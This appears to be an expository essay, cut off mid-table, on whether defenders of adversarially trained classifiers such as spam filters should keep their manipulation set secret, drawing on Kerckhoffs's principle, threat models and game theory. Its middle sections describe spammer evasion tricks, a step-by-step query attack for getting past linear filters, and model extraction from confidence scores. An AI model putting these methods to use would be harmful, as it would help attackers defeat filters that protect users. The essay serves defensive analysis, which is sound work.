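# Kerckhoffs's principle and adversarial training: should defenders assume the attacker knows the manipulation set?

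## Kerckhoffs's principle, adversarial training and the sets involved

Adversarial training prepares a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, for people who alter their inputs to get past it. The defender picks a set of alterations and trains the classifier on the worst of them. Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century military cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Researchers who test adversarially trained classifiers generally follow this principle and assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, which would include the set of alterations. People who run classifiers have the more practical worry of whether keeping the set secret would make an attacker's work any harder.

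Suppose a company runs a filter against spam and abuse. Spammers evade it by misspelling telltale words, rewording their messages, or encoding the text in a format such as Base64, which turns it into a string of unrelated-looking characters. The company's engineers list such tricks, use the list to generate altered copies of known spam, and train the filter until it catches them. The company must then decide whether to publish the list in a paper or keep it secret. If it publishes, outsiders can point out tricks the list is missing, but spammers can also find those gaps and have no reason to report them.

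Google has published a list of this kind. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model that turns words into numbers for a text classifier, so that a misspelled word gets numbers close to those of the correct one. Ordinary people make typos in about 16 to 19% of search queries, and Bursztein and colleagues note that spammers use far more. The model was trained on 22 kinds of typo in four families (deletion, insertion, substitution and transposition), with at most four typos in a word and at most a quarter of its length affected. An appendix gives the full list, and anyone can download the code and the trained model, so a spammer can look up both the typos and the limits. The 22 typos don't include rewording a sentence, and Base64 encoding goes well beyond the limit of four typos in a word.

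### A system that can fall into enemy hands

The principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The cipher should be unbreakable in practice, work over the telegraph, be portable and be easy to use. The system must also not depend on staying secret, so that its capture does no harm, and the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they like.

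Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the material part of the system, its tables, dictionaries and devices, and said explicitly that he did not mean the key. An army has to give those materials to many people, and any engagement can put one in enemy hands, even if there are no traitors. For that reason alone, he was ready to condemn the codebook that the French army was then using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were welcome to copy. After a codebook leaks, every post that held it needs a new one, which is harder than changing a leaked key.

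In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to a reprint of the English translation, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people remember the requirement that a system stay secure in enemy hands but tend to forget the requirement that its key be changeable. A cipher with a public design fits the popular version of the principle, but it fails Kerckhoffs's requirements if nobody can change its key.

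Kerckhoffs's opponents thought this much security was excessive. They argued that orders in the field matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes the enemy that long to break is good enough, and the key can be changed afterwards. Kerckhoffs answered that many messages stay sensitive for longer, that breaking one message exposes every other message under the same key, and that nobody should count on changing keys smoothly during a long campaign. His opponents may have a better case in spam filtering than they had in war, since a spammer's mailing can be over in an afternoon and delaying the spammer by a few hours might be worthwhile.

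Claude Shannon made the same assumption in his 1949 mathematical treatment of ciphers, and it is usually quoted in his words, "the enemy knows the system". He defended it as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run, because a cryptographer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He also pointed out that the assumption is weaker than it seems. If the enemy does not know which of three ciphers an army uses, one can treat the choice of cipher as part of the key and assign each a probability. The question then becomes how many designs the enemy has to consider and how likely each one is, rather than simply whether the design is secret.

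The standard statement of Kerckhoffs's principle in computing is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argue that keys and passwords are easier to protect than a whole mechanism. If security rests only on keys and passwords, many people can review the mechanism without the review doing damage, and doubtful users can check that the system is adequate before they rely on it. They add that it isn't realistic to keep a widely distributed system secret anyway. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the relevant page in *Principles*, for a university course on computer security.

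According to a footnote on the same page, people used to military security mostly agree that a mechanism should not depend on the attacker's ignorance, but some would still keep the design secret. Their reason is that secrecy makes breaking in harder and, especially, increases the attacker's risk of getting caught.

As the dissenters have noticed, a defender can design a system as though the attacker knew everything about it and still decline to publish the details. Kerckhoffs's principle governs the design, not the decision to publish. It rules out *relying* on the secrecy of the design for protection, which security people call security through obscurity. The spam company could follow the principle by testing its filter against someone who has read the list, and still keep the list secret.

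### What adversarial training optimises

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has designed to make a classifier err. The best-known ones are images with changes too small for a person to notice, which neural networks nevertheless misclassify. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem in a form that has stuck. With slightly different letters, it is

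$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{x'\in U(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\ \right]$$

Here $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct label, drawn from a distribution $D$ of examples. The classifier's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. $U(x)$ is the manipulation set, the altered versions of $x$ that the defender considers possible. Reading the formula from the inside out, the defender finds, for each example, the version in $U(x)$ with the largest loss, averages those losses over the examples, and chooses the weights that make the average as small as possible.

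Suppose a spam message reads "free pills", and $U$ contains that text along with "fr33 pills" and "free p1lls". Suppose also that the filter assigns these three a probability of being spam of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20. A common choice of loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer, which gives 0.05, 0.51 and 1.61. Ordinary training counts the 0.05, and there is little left to fix. Adversarial training counts the 1.61. (RETVec is a looser relative of this method, since Bursztein and colleagues drew their typos at random and did not search for the worst one.)

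For images, Mądry and colleagues let $U(x)$ contain every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

$$U(x)=\{x' : |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i\}$$

That set holds too many pictures to try one by one, so they search it for one with a high loss. They start from a random point in the set, find which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, take a small step that way, bring any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back within that limit, and repeat. Their best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a robust accuracy (the share of inputs classified correctly under attack) of more than 89% against the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, robust accuracy was 46%.

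If the loss is small for every member of $U(x)$, then no manipulation in $U(x)$ works. The formula gives no assurance about manipulations outside $U(x)$. Even inside the set, the search used in practice can miss a bad case. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on some images without finding an outlier, which is good evidence but not proof.

### The reachable set and the trained set

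So far $U$ has been whatever the defender chose to put in it. The attacker has a set too. Call the manipulations that the attacker can in fact carry out the reachable set, $R(x)$, and the manipulations that the defender trained the classifier to withstand the trained set, $T(x)$. Training brings down the worst loss over $T(x)$. Once the filter is in service, the loss that matters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ \max_{x'\in R(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\ \right]$$

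and nothing forces the two to agree. Manipulations in the reachable set but outside the trained set are uncovered. For a filter that has practised only on typos, a paraphrase is uncovered. The mismatch can also run the other way, when the trained set contains changes that no attacker could make. Those use up training effort but leave no opening.

A spammer knows the reachable set because it consists of things the spammer can do. Spammers know which spellings a customer will still read as the name of a drug, and can find out which encodings a mail program will display. The company may know the set poorly, and the set changes when someone invents a new trick. Since the attacker already knows the reachable set, the company can hide only the trained set, and doing so would hide which reachable manipulations the trained set omits.

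Knowing the trained set, knowing the weights and being able to try messages on the filter are three different things. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli ask separately whether the attacker knows the training data, the classifier's features, the learning algorithm, the trained parameters and the feedback the classifier gives to queries. The trained set belongs somewhere between the training data and the learning algorithm, because the defender's code generates the altered copies.

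Someone who steals the company's list learns which tricks the engineers thought of, but not which messages get through, since training may have failed on some listed tricks and carried over to some unlisted ones. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need the list to look for manipulations that get through, because they can compute the filter's verdict on any message. A spammer who has stolen nothing may still be able to open an account with the mail provider, send messages to it and see which ones land in the spam folder.

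The results of Mądry and colleagues give some idea of how much knowing the weights helps an attacker. They also tested attacks by someone without access to the network, including attacks through a surrogate model, a stand-in classifier on which the attacker prepares inputs meant to fool the real one. Accuracy on MNIST was 89% when the attacker had the weights and more than 95% when the attacker did not. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 46% to 64%. The pixel bound was public and the same in both cases, so the gap reflects what attackers lose without the weights and is not evidence for or against hiding a trained set.

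### Threat models and permissible secrets

A threat model is a statement of what a defender assumes about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The spammer's goal is to have spam pass as legitimate mail; sending a legitimate message to the spam folder doesn't help the spammer. Capabilities are the changes the attacker can make, so they include the defender's best guess at the reachable set. Knowledge includes whether the attacker has seen the trained set.

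Researchers usually sort an attacker's knowledge into levels. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. These labels are coarse. Carlini and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker with a limited number of queries, one who sees the classifier's probabilities, one who sees only its final answer, and even one who has the training data. The label therefore doesn't establish whether an attacker knows the manipulation set, such as a list of typos.

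They argue that the threat model should grant the attacker complete knowledge of how the defence works. Citing Kerckhoffs, they consider it unreasonable to suppose that the algorithm can stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. The tests that count are therefore adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. People tuned the existing attacks against existing defences, so the failure of one against a new defence is weak evidence of what someone who had studied that defence could do.

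They do leave room for a secret, and put two conditions on it:

- The defender can easily replace it. If the secret leaks, there must be an efficient way to generate a new one.
- An attacker cannot extract it. Someone who is free to query the system should not be able to learn anything about the secret from the answers.

Their example of an acceptable secret is randomness that the system draws afresh for each input. An attacker can know the distribution without knowing the draw. Their example of a bad secret is a single random vector that the system adds to every output. An attacker who knows roughly what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector. A list of manipulations does not closely resemble either example, and it is not obvious whether one could meet both conditions.

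This advice is for people who test defences, and it partly reflects researchers' need for claims of robustness that others can try to refute. It is a weaker guide to what actual spammers know. Carlini and colleagues say that protecting a particular spam detector, whose attackers cannot access the model directly, requires a very different evaluation from measuring how a self-driving car's vision performs in the worst case. Biggio and colleagues propose a softer rule, asking only for realistic and minimal assumptions about what can stay fully secret.

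Biggio and colleagues also argue for security by design over obscurity. If a defender anticipates attacks before deployment, the attacker needs more time, skill and money to find a weakness, which delays each round of the arms race. The military dissenters in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote defended secret designs in much the same terms. If both sides are arguing from delay, they disagree at least partly about how much delay each approach produces.

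### Trained sets that match no real attacker

All of this assumes that the trained set is related to what attackers do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, think that it mostly is not. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random, may change it by a small bounded amount, and wins if the classifier errs. They also looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need to make imperceptible changes, and could not find a convincing example.

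Real attackers tend to have more freedom than that. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with it. A thief with a stolen phone can show anything to its face-recognition camera. A spammer can write any message that gets through and still contains the advertisement, rather than slightly altering a random message. Papers in this field often mention an attacker who alters a stop sign very slightly so that self-driving cars misread it, but Gilmer and colleagues argue that knocking the sign over would be easier.

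They also tested this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its own pixel bound of 0.3. When they altered only the background and left the digit perfectly readable, robust accuracy was 0%. In another test, they drew lines across the image at random angles, one per try, until the network made a mistake. The median number of tries was six. This attack used no knowledge of the weights, the architecture or the training data, and hiding the pixel bound would not have hindered it.

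The number six should not be given too much weight, because MNIST is a toy problem, the queries carried no penalty, and Gilmer and colleagues knew what the network had been trained to resist. A spammer whose account closes after a few suspicious messages is in a worse position. But the result shows that secrecy offers little protection when the uncovered manipulations are so plentiful that random guessing finds them.

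Carlini and colleagues (Ian Goodfellow is an author of both papers) concede much of this. They call the pixel-bound threat model "highly limited" but defend it as an exercise, arguing that a classifier that cannot withstand small bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. That seems a fair defence of the research, but it does not much help a company decide what to do with its list, because a classifier that passes the exercise may still fail a harder test.

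Gilmer and colleagues speak well of earlier work on email by D. Sculley, Gabriel Wachman and Carla Brodley, who built a classifier to withstand a tactic spammers were using at the time, misspelling the words that filters associate with spam. The classifier would still have made errors in the worst case, but the trained set came from observed attacks. Secrecy is worth arguing about only for sets like that one, which cover a good part of what spammers can do and so give them a reason to find out what is not covered.

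## What hiding the trained set can and cannot do: a simple model

Hiding a trained set can matter only if the set has gaps. If the company's filter withstands every manipulation in the reachable set, a spammer who reads the list of tricks learns that none of them will work. Secrecy might waste some of the spammer's time, but it blocks no additional spam. If the filter misses some reachable manipulations, those get through whether or not the company publishes its list, and secrecy can at most make the spammer search for them.

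The protection gained by making an attacker search depends on how long the search takes and how much each failed attempt sets the attacker back. The model below assigns rough numbers to both. It doesn't come from a published source and its round figures are invented, so its results are only as reliable as its assumptions.

### Searching for a gap

Suppose spammers have 20 families of manipulation, such as typos, paraphrase and Base64 encoding, and the company has trained its filter on 15 of them. The filter catches every message from those 15 families and misses every message from the other five. A spammer who knows all 20 families but not which ones the filter covers would naturally try them in random order without repeating any.

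A spammer who has seen the list needs one try. One who hasn't needs, on average,

$$\frac{20+1}{5+1}=3.5$$

tries. To see why, imagine the 20 families shuffled into a line. The five uncovered ones divide the 15 covered ones into six stretches, which have an average length of 15/6, or 2.5. The spammer fails through the first stretch and then succeeds.

Secrecy therefore causes this spammer an average of two and a half blocked messages, which is negligible for someone who sends millions. Secrecy matters more when failure has serious consequences. A spammer who gets only one try succeeds 25% of the time without the list and always with it. Now suppose that each failure carries a 50% chance of a permanent ban. Without the list, the spammer has a 25% chance of succeeding on the first try, a 9.9% chance of failing once, escaping the ban and succeeding on the second, a 3.8% chance of getting through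 on the third, and so on, for a total of about 41%.

The company needs both the ban and the secret list here. If it publishes the list, a spammer who has read it never fails, so the ban catches nobody. If it keeps the list secret but bans nobody, it gains two and a half messages. Combining the two makes the best case for the dissenters in Saltzer and Schroeder's footnote, who wanted secrecy partly because it raises an attacker's risk of getting caught. But the ban must keep the spammer out, because one who can replace a closed account loses only 1.25 accounts on average before finding a gap.

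Secrecy also works less well against many attackers. If ten spammers each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94%. That spammer can then post the trick on a forum or sell it, leaving the other nine as well informed as if they had read the list.

All of these figures depend on how much of the reachable set the company has covered:

| Families covered, out of 20 | Average tries to find a gap | Success with one try | Success with a 50% ban risk per failure | At least one success among ten single tries |
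|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 50% | 67% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 3.5 | 25% | 41% | 94% |
| 18 | 7 | 10% | 19% | 65% |
| 19 | 10.5 | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | no gap | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Secrecy helps a company most when it has closed nearly every gap, though it no longer helps once every gap is closed. If the company has covered 19 of the 20 families, ten spammers who don't have the list and get one try each will usually all fail. The company would prefer to train on the last family too, but it may not know which one that is. A spammer with the list could find out by comparing it with the tricks in use.

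### The trained set as a key

Kerckhoffs's principle permits a secret key, so a company might defend keeping its list secret by calling the list a key. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 families out of 20, so the list is equivalent to a key of about 14 bits. That would be too short for a cipher, because a computer could try every possibility immediately. But a spammer has to send a message to test a guess, so the short length alone doesn't make the secrecy useless.

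The bigger problem is that the spammer doesn't need the whole key. Learning that one particular family is uncovered reduces the 15,504 possibilities to 3,876, which amounts to two bits of information. Those two bits are enough for the spammer to get through without learning the other twelve, whereas someone who learned two bits of a good cipher's key still couldn't read the message.

Even 14 bits is generous, because it assumes that every choice of 15 families is equally likely. Engineers probably start with well-known tricks, so an attacker who can guess how engineers think will find some lists much more likely than others.

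Carlini and colleagues allowed a defence to rest on a secret that the defender can easily replace and that an attacker can't extract. A trained set meets neither condition well. To replace it, the company has to retrain the filter and decide what the new list should contain. Dropping a family from the old list reopens a gap that training had closed. Adding a family closes a gap and is well worth doing, but it doesn't work as a change of key, because a spammer who knows the old list still knows most of what the new one covers. Choosing at random among several trained filters would come closer to a replaceable key, which is a question for game theory.

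In this model, a spammer can extract the entire list by sending twenty messages, one from each family. The company can limit how many messages an account sends, but it can't easily hide the verdict from a spammer who owns the receiving mailbox.

A classifier that reports a confidence score gives away more with each answer. Kumar and Mehta (2017), in *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, describe how Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models from commercial prediction services. One common type, logistic regression, multiplies each of an input's $d$ features by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability $p$. Anyone who sees $p$ can undo the conversion:

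$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Each query then gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights $w$ and the constant $\beta$, so $d+1$ well-chosen queries are enough to recover them all. Withholding the scores did not stop the copying, but the attacker needed up to 100 times as many queries. An attacker who recovers the weights is as well off as one who stole them, and does not need the list.

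### Evading a filter without learning its rule

A spammer does not need to copy the whole filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied the smaller task of learning just enough about a classifier to get past it. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, which they considered unrealistic. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can check whether the filter blocks any other message. The attacker also has an ideal message, the one that would sell best, and wants to find the message closest to it that gets through. Lowd and Meek asked for which filters the attacker can do this with a number of queries that grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and the size of the problem.

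Linear filters do. A linear filter gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the attack goes like this:

1. Change the blocked message one feature at a time to match the passing one. At some point the verdict flips, and the last feature changed must carry some weight.
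2. Adjust that feature until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold.
3. From there, change each other feature until the verdict flips. The distance it has to move reveals its weight relative to the first.
4. Return to the ideal message and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

The result comes as close to the cheapest possible evasion as the attacker likes.

Word-based filters are harder to work out because a word is either present or absent, so the attacker can't adjust it gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. But the attacker doesn't need to know this. The attacker starts from the passing message, undoes any change from the ideal spam that turns out to be unnecessary, replaces two changes with one where possible, and stops when neither step works.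 If all changes count equally, the result never has more than twice as many changes as the minimum needed to evade the filter. The attacker can therefore get spam through while the filter's full rule stays hidden, as twelve of the fourteen bits did.

Some rules do make the attacker's search hard. Suppose a filter passes only two of all possible messages, and the attacker knows only the worse one. Finding the other takes a lucky guess or an exponentially long search. However, such a filter is unlikely to be used for email.

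Lowd and Meek tried the word-based attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The simulated spammer could use only words from a list and did not know most of the filters' 290,000 features. In half the successful runs, the evasion's adversarial cost was at most about 17% above the optimum, and in the worst run it was 50% above. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not begin because no change to the words in the two starting messages changed the filter's classification. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer would start from another pair.

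Lowd and Meek's attack took nine thousand messages, compared with three and a half in the model. Their spammer chose among at least a thousand words and wanted a nearly optimal evasion, while the spammer in the model chooses among 20 families and takes the first that works. They also designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse and noted that domain knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries. Even so, a provider that closed accounts after a few dozen blocked messages would have made this attack very expensive. Their result shows that queries can replace inside knowledge, though the provider partly controls how expensive those queries are. They left open whether what a spammer learns about a filter would remain useful if the filter were frequently retrained.

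### When the defender doesn't know the reachable set

The company's knowledge is incomplete too. It presumably left five families uncovered because its engineers hadn't thought of them or didn't know that spammers could use them. Learning theorists have studied how much worse a defender does without this knowledge, and the natural baseline is a defender who knows the reachable set exactly.

For that defender the news is good. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that learning to withstand a known manipulation set takes no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor. In both cases, if some classifier in the class under consideration makes no errors, the number of examples needed to bring the error down to $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is of the order of

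$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is: the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Their method trains many classifiers, each on a random selection that keeps every example with probability one half, and takes a majority vote. Whenever a selection includes an example, the resulting classifier must be right on every manipulation of that example. Enforcing this requires knowing what the manipulations are. (The theorem counts examples and ignores computing time, so it does not mean that robust training is cheap.)

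*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) objects to this whole approach on the grounds that the type of manipulation "realistically cannot be known by the learner". In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied a defender who knows nothing about the manipulation set in advance and learns about it only through attacks. What this defender can achieve depends on the kind of attack available.

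Suppose first that the defender has a perfect attack oracle, a procedure that takes any classifier and any example and either finds a manipulation that works or certifies that none exists. The defender can run the oracle on each training example, add every successful manipulation to the training data, update the classifier, and repeat until no attack succeeds. This works if the class of classifiers has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner by choosing examples one at a time. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no method is guaranteed to work for every manipulation set.

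That requirement is much stricter than a finite VC dimension. Filters that give each message a suspicion score and block everything above a cut-off have a VC dimension of 1. If there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, their Littlestone dimension is 10, and Montasser and colleagues proved that in the worst case the defender needs at least five queries to the oracle. If the cut-off can be any real number, the Littlestone dimension is infinite, and the defender can no longer guarantee success at a task that is easy when the manipulation set is known. These lower bounds hold even for a defender who knows the distribution of unaltered messages perfectly, so collecting more ordinary mail does not make up for a lack of attack examples.

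A perfect oracle is usually unavailable, since somebody has to program the manipulation set into it. A defender with an imperfect attack program, such as the step-by-step search that Mądry and colleagues used, can keep a classifier that has survived enough attacks in a row. Montasser and colleagues proved that such a classifier will probably withstand further attacks by the same program, but their guarantee does not cover a better attacker.

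The defender may also face a live attacker who knows both the manipulation set and the current classifier. After each successful attack, the defender sees the altered input, learns its correct label and updates the classifier. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the defender can limit the total number of successful attacks by any such attacker to at most the Littlestone dimension of the class. This guarantee doesn't depend on secrecy, but it requires the defender to notice every successful attack.

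Failed attacks are less useful for this purpose. In the model of the 20 families, every blocked message comes from a family that the filter already covers, so the failures that secrecy causes can help the company decide whom to ban but not what to train on next.

#### Partial knowledge

Most defenders know something about what attackers can do. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) considered a defender who knows that the attacker's true manipulation set belongs to some collection of candidates. If the candidates are nested, as in "at most one typo", "at most two typos" and so on, the defender can learn a robust classifier from ordinary examples, provided that the class of classifiers has finite VC dimension and one of them withstands the true set without error. The defender trains against the largest candidate set that some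 classifier in the class can withstand on the training data, which also covers all the smaller sets. Their bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with the VC dimension, so the result mainly proves that robust learning is possible in this setting.

Ordinary examples are no longer enough if the candidates form two separate nested families, say typos up to some unknown number or paraphrases up to some unknown degree. Protecting against one may conflict with protecting against the other, and the defender can't tell from unaltered data which one the attacker uses. A perfect attack oracle solves that problem, but not every problem. Lechner and colleagues give an example in which half the inputs lie at −3 on a line, the other half lie at 3, and the two halves have different labels. The classifier has to put a cut-off between them. An attacker can move the inputs at −3 by up to $a$ and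 those at 3 by up to $b$, and the defender knows only that $a+b=6$. The two ranges then meet at a single unknown point. A cut-off anywhere else fails on half the inputs, and no finite number of queries is guaranteed to find that point.

The defender can solve this problem by letting the classifier abstain. The defender trains one classifier as if only the inputs on the left could move and another as if only those on the right could, and abstains wherever the two disagree. Unaltered inputs still get an answer, and altered ones get the right answer or none. This counts as success only if abstaining on a manipulated input carries no penalty. A mail provider might come close to meeting that condition by holding odd-looking messages for review, but reviewing them takes work.

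A long list of candidate sets matters less if attackers reveal themselves over time. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) proves bounds on a defender's mistakes that grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 families from 20, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 14. But the defender in that paper sees the original input and its correct label after every round, whereas a mail provider normally sees only the message the spammer sent.

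Shao, Blum and Montasser (2023) found in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* that this difference can be enormous. In their setting, each person can alter an application or a message by a different amount, and the defender doesn't know anyone's limit. Suppose that the defender has 1,000 candidate classifiers, one of which is right, and that each person can move their input any distance up to their limit. A defender who sees each person's original input before choosing a classifier makes at most about ten mistakes. The defender chooses the candidate whose acceptance region lies at the median distance from that input, so any mistake eliminates half the remaining candidates. A defender who sees the original only afterwards can't do this, and in the worst case makes 999 mistakes, eliminating one candidate at a time. If the possible alterations don't form a simple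 range of distances, seeing the original first doesn't help much, and the worst-case number of mistakes is again roughly proportional to the number of candidates.

Theorists constructed these worst cases to be difficult, and real spam may be easier to handle. Defenders can also use practical methods to learn about a reachable set from data. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) describes a way to fit a manipulation set to examples of altered inputs, and a defender can then use the fitted set for training. A company with a good archive of past spam could do something similar, though the archive would contain only the tricks the company had noticed.

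### What an observed attack reveals about the attacker

When the company catches an attack, it would like to know what else the attacker can do. Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026) proved in *SHERLOC* that, at least for linear models, the company can't determine this from the attack alone. They describe an attacker by knowledge (what the attacker believes the model to be), capability (which changes the attacker can make) and objective. For any observed attack and any choice of two of these, some choice of the third makes the attack optimal. A spammer who sends a message with three typos may be unable to make more, may believe that three are enough, or may want the text to stay readable.

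The proof for capability assumes an attacker who wants to shift the model's output as far as possible, by some measure. Choi and colleagues limit this attacker's changes by the same measure, and set the limit at the value the observed attack achieved. No permitted attack can score higher, so the observed one is optimal. The construction is a little artificial, because every other attack at the limit is equally good for this attacker. But it is enough to show that a single attack proves only that one manipulation is in the reachable set, not what else the set contains.

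Choi and colleagues then built a program that infers an attacker consistent with the observed attacks. For linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but often inferred the wrong attacker. On a scale where 1 means full recovery and 0 means no improvement on the initial guess, its score for recovering the attacker's capability on synthetic data fell from 1.00 with two input features to 0.07 with sixteen, even with some extra information about the attacker. Attacks on curved (polynomial) models revealed more, because the best attack on these models varies from input to input. The score stayed at about 1 on synthetic data but was only 0.19 to 0.49 on a dataset of handwritten digits.

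A wrong guess about the attacker can still be useful. Choi and colleagues report that defences built on the inferred attacker achieved about 90 to 100% of the improvement that knowing the true attacker would have brought. But nearly all of that evidence concerns the attacker's knowledge, and a little concerns its objectives. For capability, which a reachable set describes, even perfect information improved the defence too little for them to interpret the comparison. Their defender also knew the attacker's mathematical form and had the original inputs. Their results are therefore encouraging about defending against more of the same attack, but they don't show that a defender can use the manipulations it has caught to infer ones its training doesn't cover.

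### What the model leaves out

The model treats all 20 families as equally easy to think of, but real ones aren't. If the company covers the 15 tricks that spammers try first, a spammer who works from the most obvious to the least fails 15 times before succeeding, instead of the model's average of two and a half. A secret list is then worth much more, especially with bans. If spammers favour a trick that the engineers have never heard of, the first try succeeds and the secret is worth nothing. Families also differ in how much of the advertisement survives them, but that by itself doesn't help the company, because if a spammer tries them in order of preference, the first one that works is also the best available.

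Spammers can also learn about other families from a single failure. Suppose the 20 families fall into four groups of five similar tricks, and the company has covered three groups completely and missed the fourth. A spammer who moves to a new group after each failure needs 2.5 tries on average instead of 3.5, because one blocked misspelling suggests that the filter will catch the others too. Lowd and Meek's attack goes much further, using every verdict to choose the next message.

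Finally, no filter divides its inputs so cleanly. Training fails on some listed tricks and carries over to some unlisted ones, and experiments have measured how much. Suppose that a message from a covered family gets through 20% of the time and one from an uncovered family 80% of the time. On a single try, a spammer who has the list succeeds 80% of the time and a spammer without it 35% of the time. Having the list therefore raises the success rate by 45 percentage points, compared with 75 when the filter was perfect on 15 families and useless on the other five.

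## Game theory: a public policy with a secret random choice

A company with several trained filters can pick one at random for each message. It can publish each filter's trained set and selection probability, and keep only the choice for each message secret. Game theorists have a standard way to determine whether a spammer gains from reading this announcement, and in a large class of games the spammer gains nothing.

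### Moving at the same time and moving second

Suppose the company has two filters, one trained on typos and the other on paraphrases. A spammer must choose one of the two tricks. The spammer then gets 20% of messages past the filter trained on that trick and 80% past the other. Every message that gets through is a gain for the spammer and an equal loss for the company, so this is a zero-sum game.

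If the company always uses the typo filter and the spammer knows it, the spammer paraphrases and gets 80% through. If the company tosses a coin to pick the filter for each message, the spammer gets 50% through with either trick. Game theorists call a fixed choice a pure strategy and a random choice with set probabilities a mixed strategy.

How much the spammer knows depends on the order of moves. If both sides choose at the same time, neither can react to the other. In a Stackelberg game, the company goes first and the spammer sees its strategy, then picks the best reply. Moving second helps the spammer a lot against a pure strategy, but it doesn't help against the coin, because a spammer who knows about the coin still doesn't know how it will land.

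John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices. Let $M$ be the table of the attacker's payoffs, $p$ the attacker's probabilities and $q$ the defender's. Then

$$\min_{q}\max_{p}\ p^{\top}Mq \;=\; \max_{p}\min_{q}\ p^{\top}Mq$$

On the left side of the equation, the defender announces probabilities and the attacker replies; on the right, the order is reversed. By the minimax theorem, the two sides are equal, so neither player gains by moving second. Their common value is called the value of the game. It is also the attacker's payoff when the two choose at the same time and neither could do better by changing strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium).

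Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the theorem with rock-paper-scissors. Announcing that you will play rock is a bad idea, but announcing that you will play each option with probability one third does no harm. He also distinguishes committing publicly to a mixed strategy from randomising privately over which pure strategy to commit to publicly. In the second case, randomising is pointless because the opponent sees the chosen strategy before replying.

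### What disclosing a defence costs

The most direct evidence that disclosure can hurt a defender comes from *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). In it, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum asked whether the provider of an image classifier should reveal that it has defended its model against adversarial examples, which discloses much less than revealing the set of manipulations used in training.

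Fenaux and colleagues assume an attacker who can't see the target model's weights or query it. The attacker prepares an altered image on a surrogate model and submits it once. They chose this attacker because a provider can keep its weights secret and limit queries, but still has to accept individual images.

They collected 190 public models and excluded nine that did not work with at least one of the attacks. They used 18 of the remaining 181 as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public benchmark of classifiers designed to withstand small changes to each pixel. They ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The table gives the targets' error rates, in per cent, averaged over the nine attacks, when the surrogate was a defended model of middling robustness.

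| Dataset and target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
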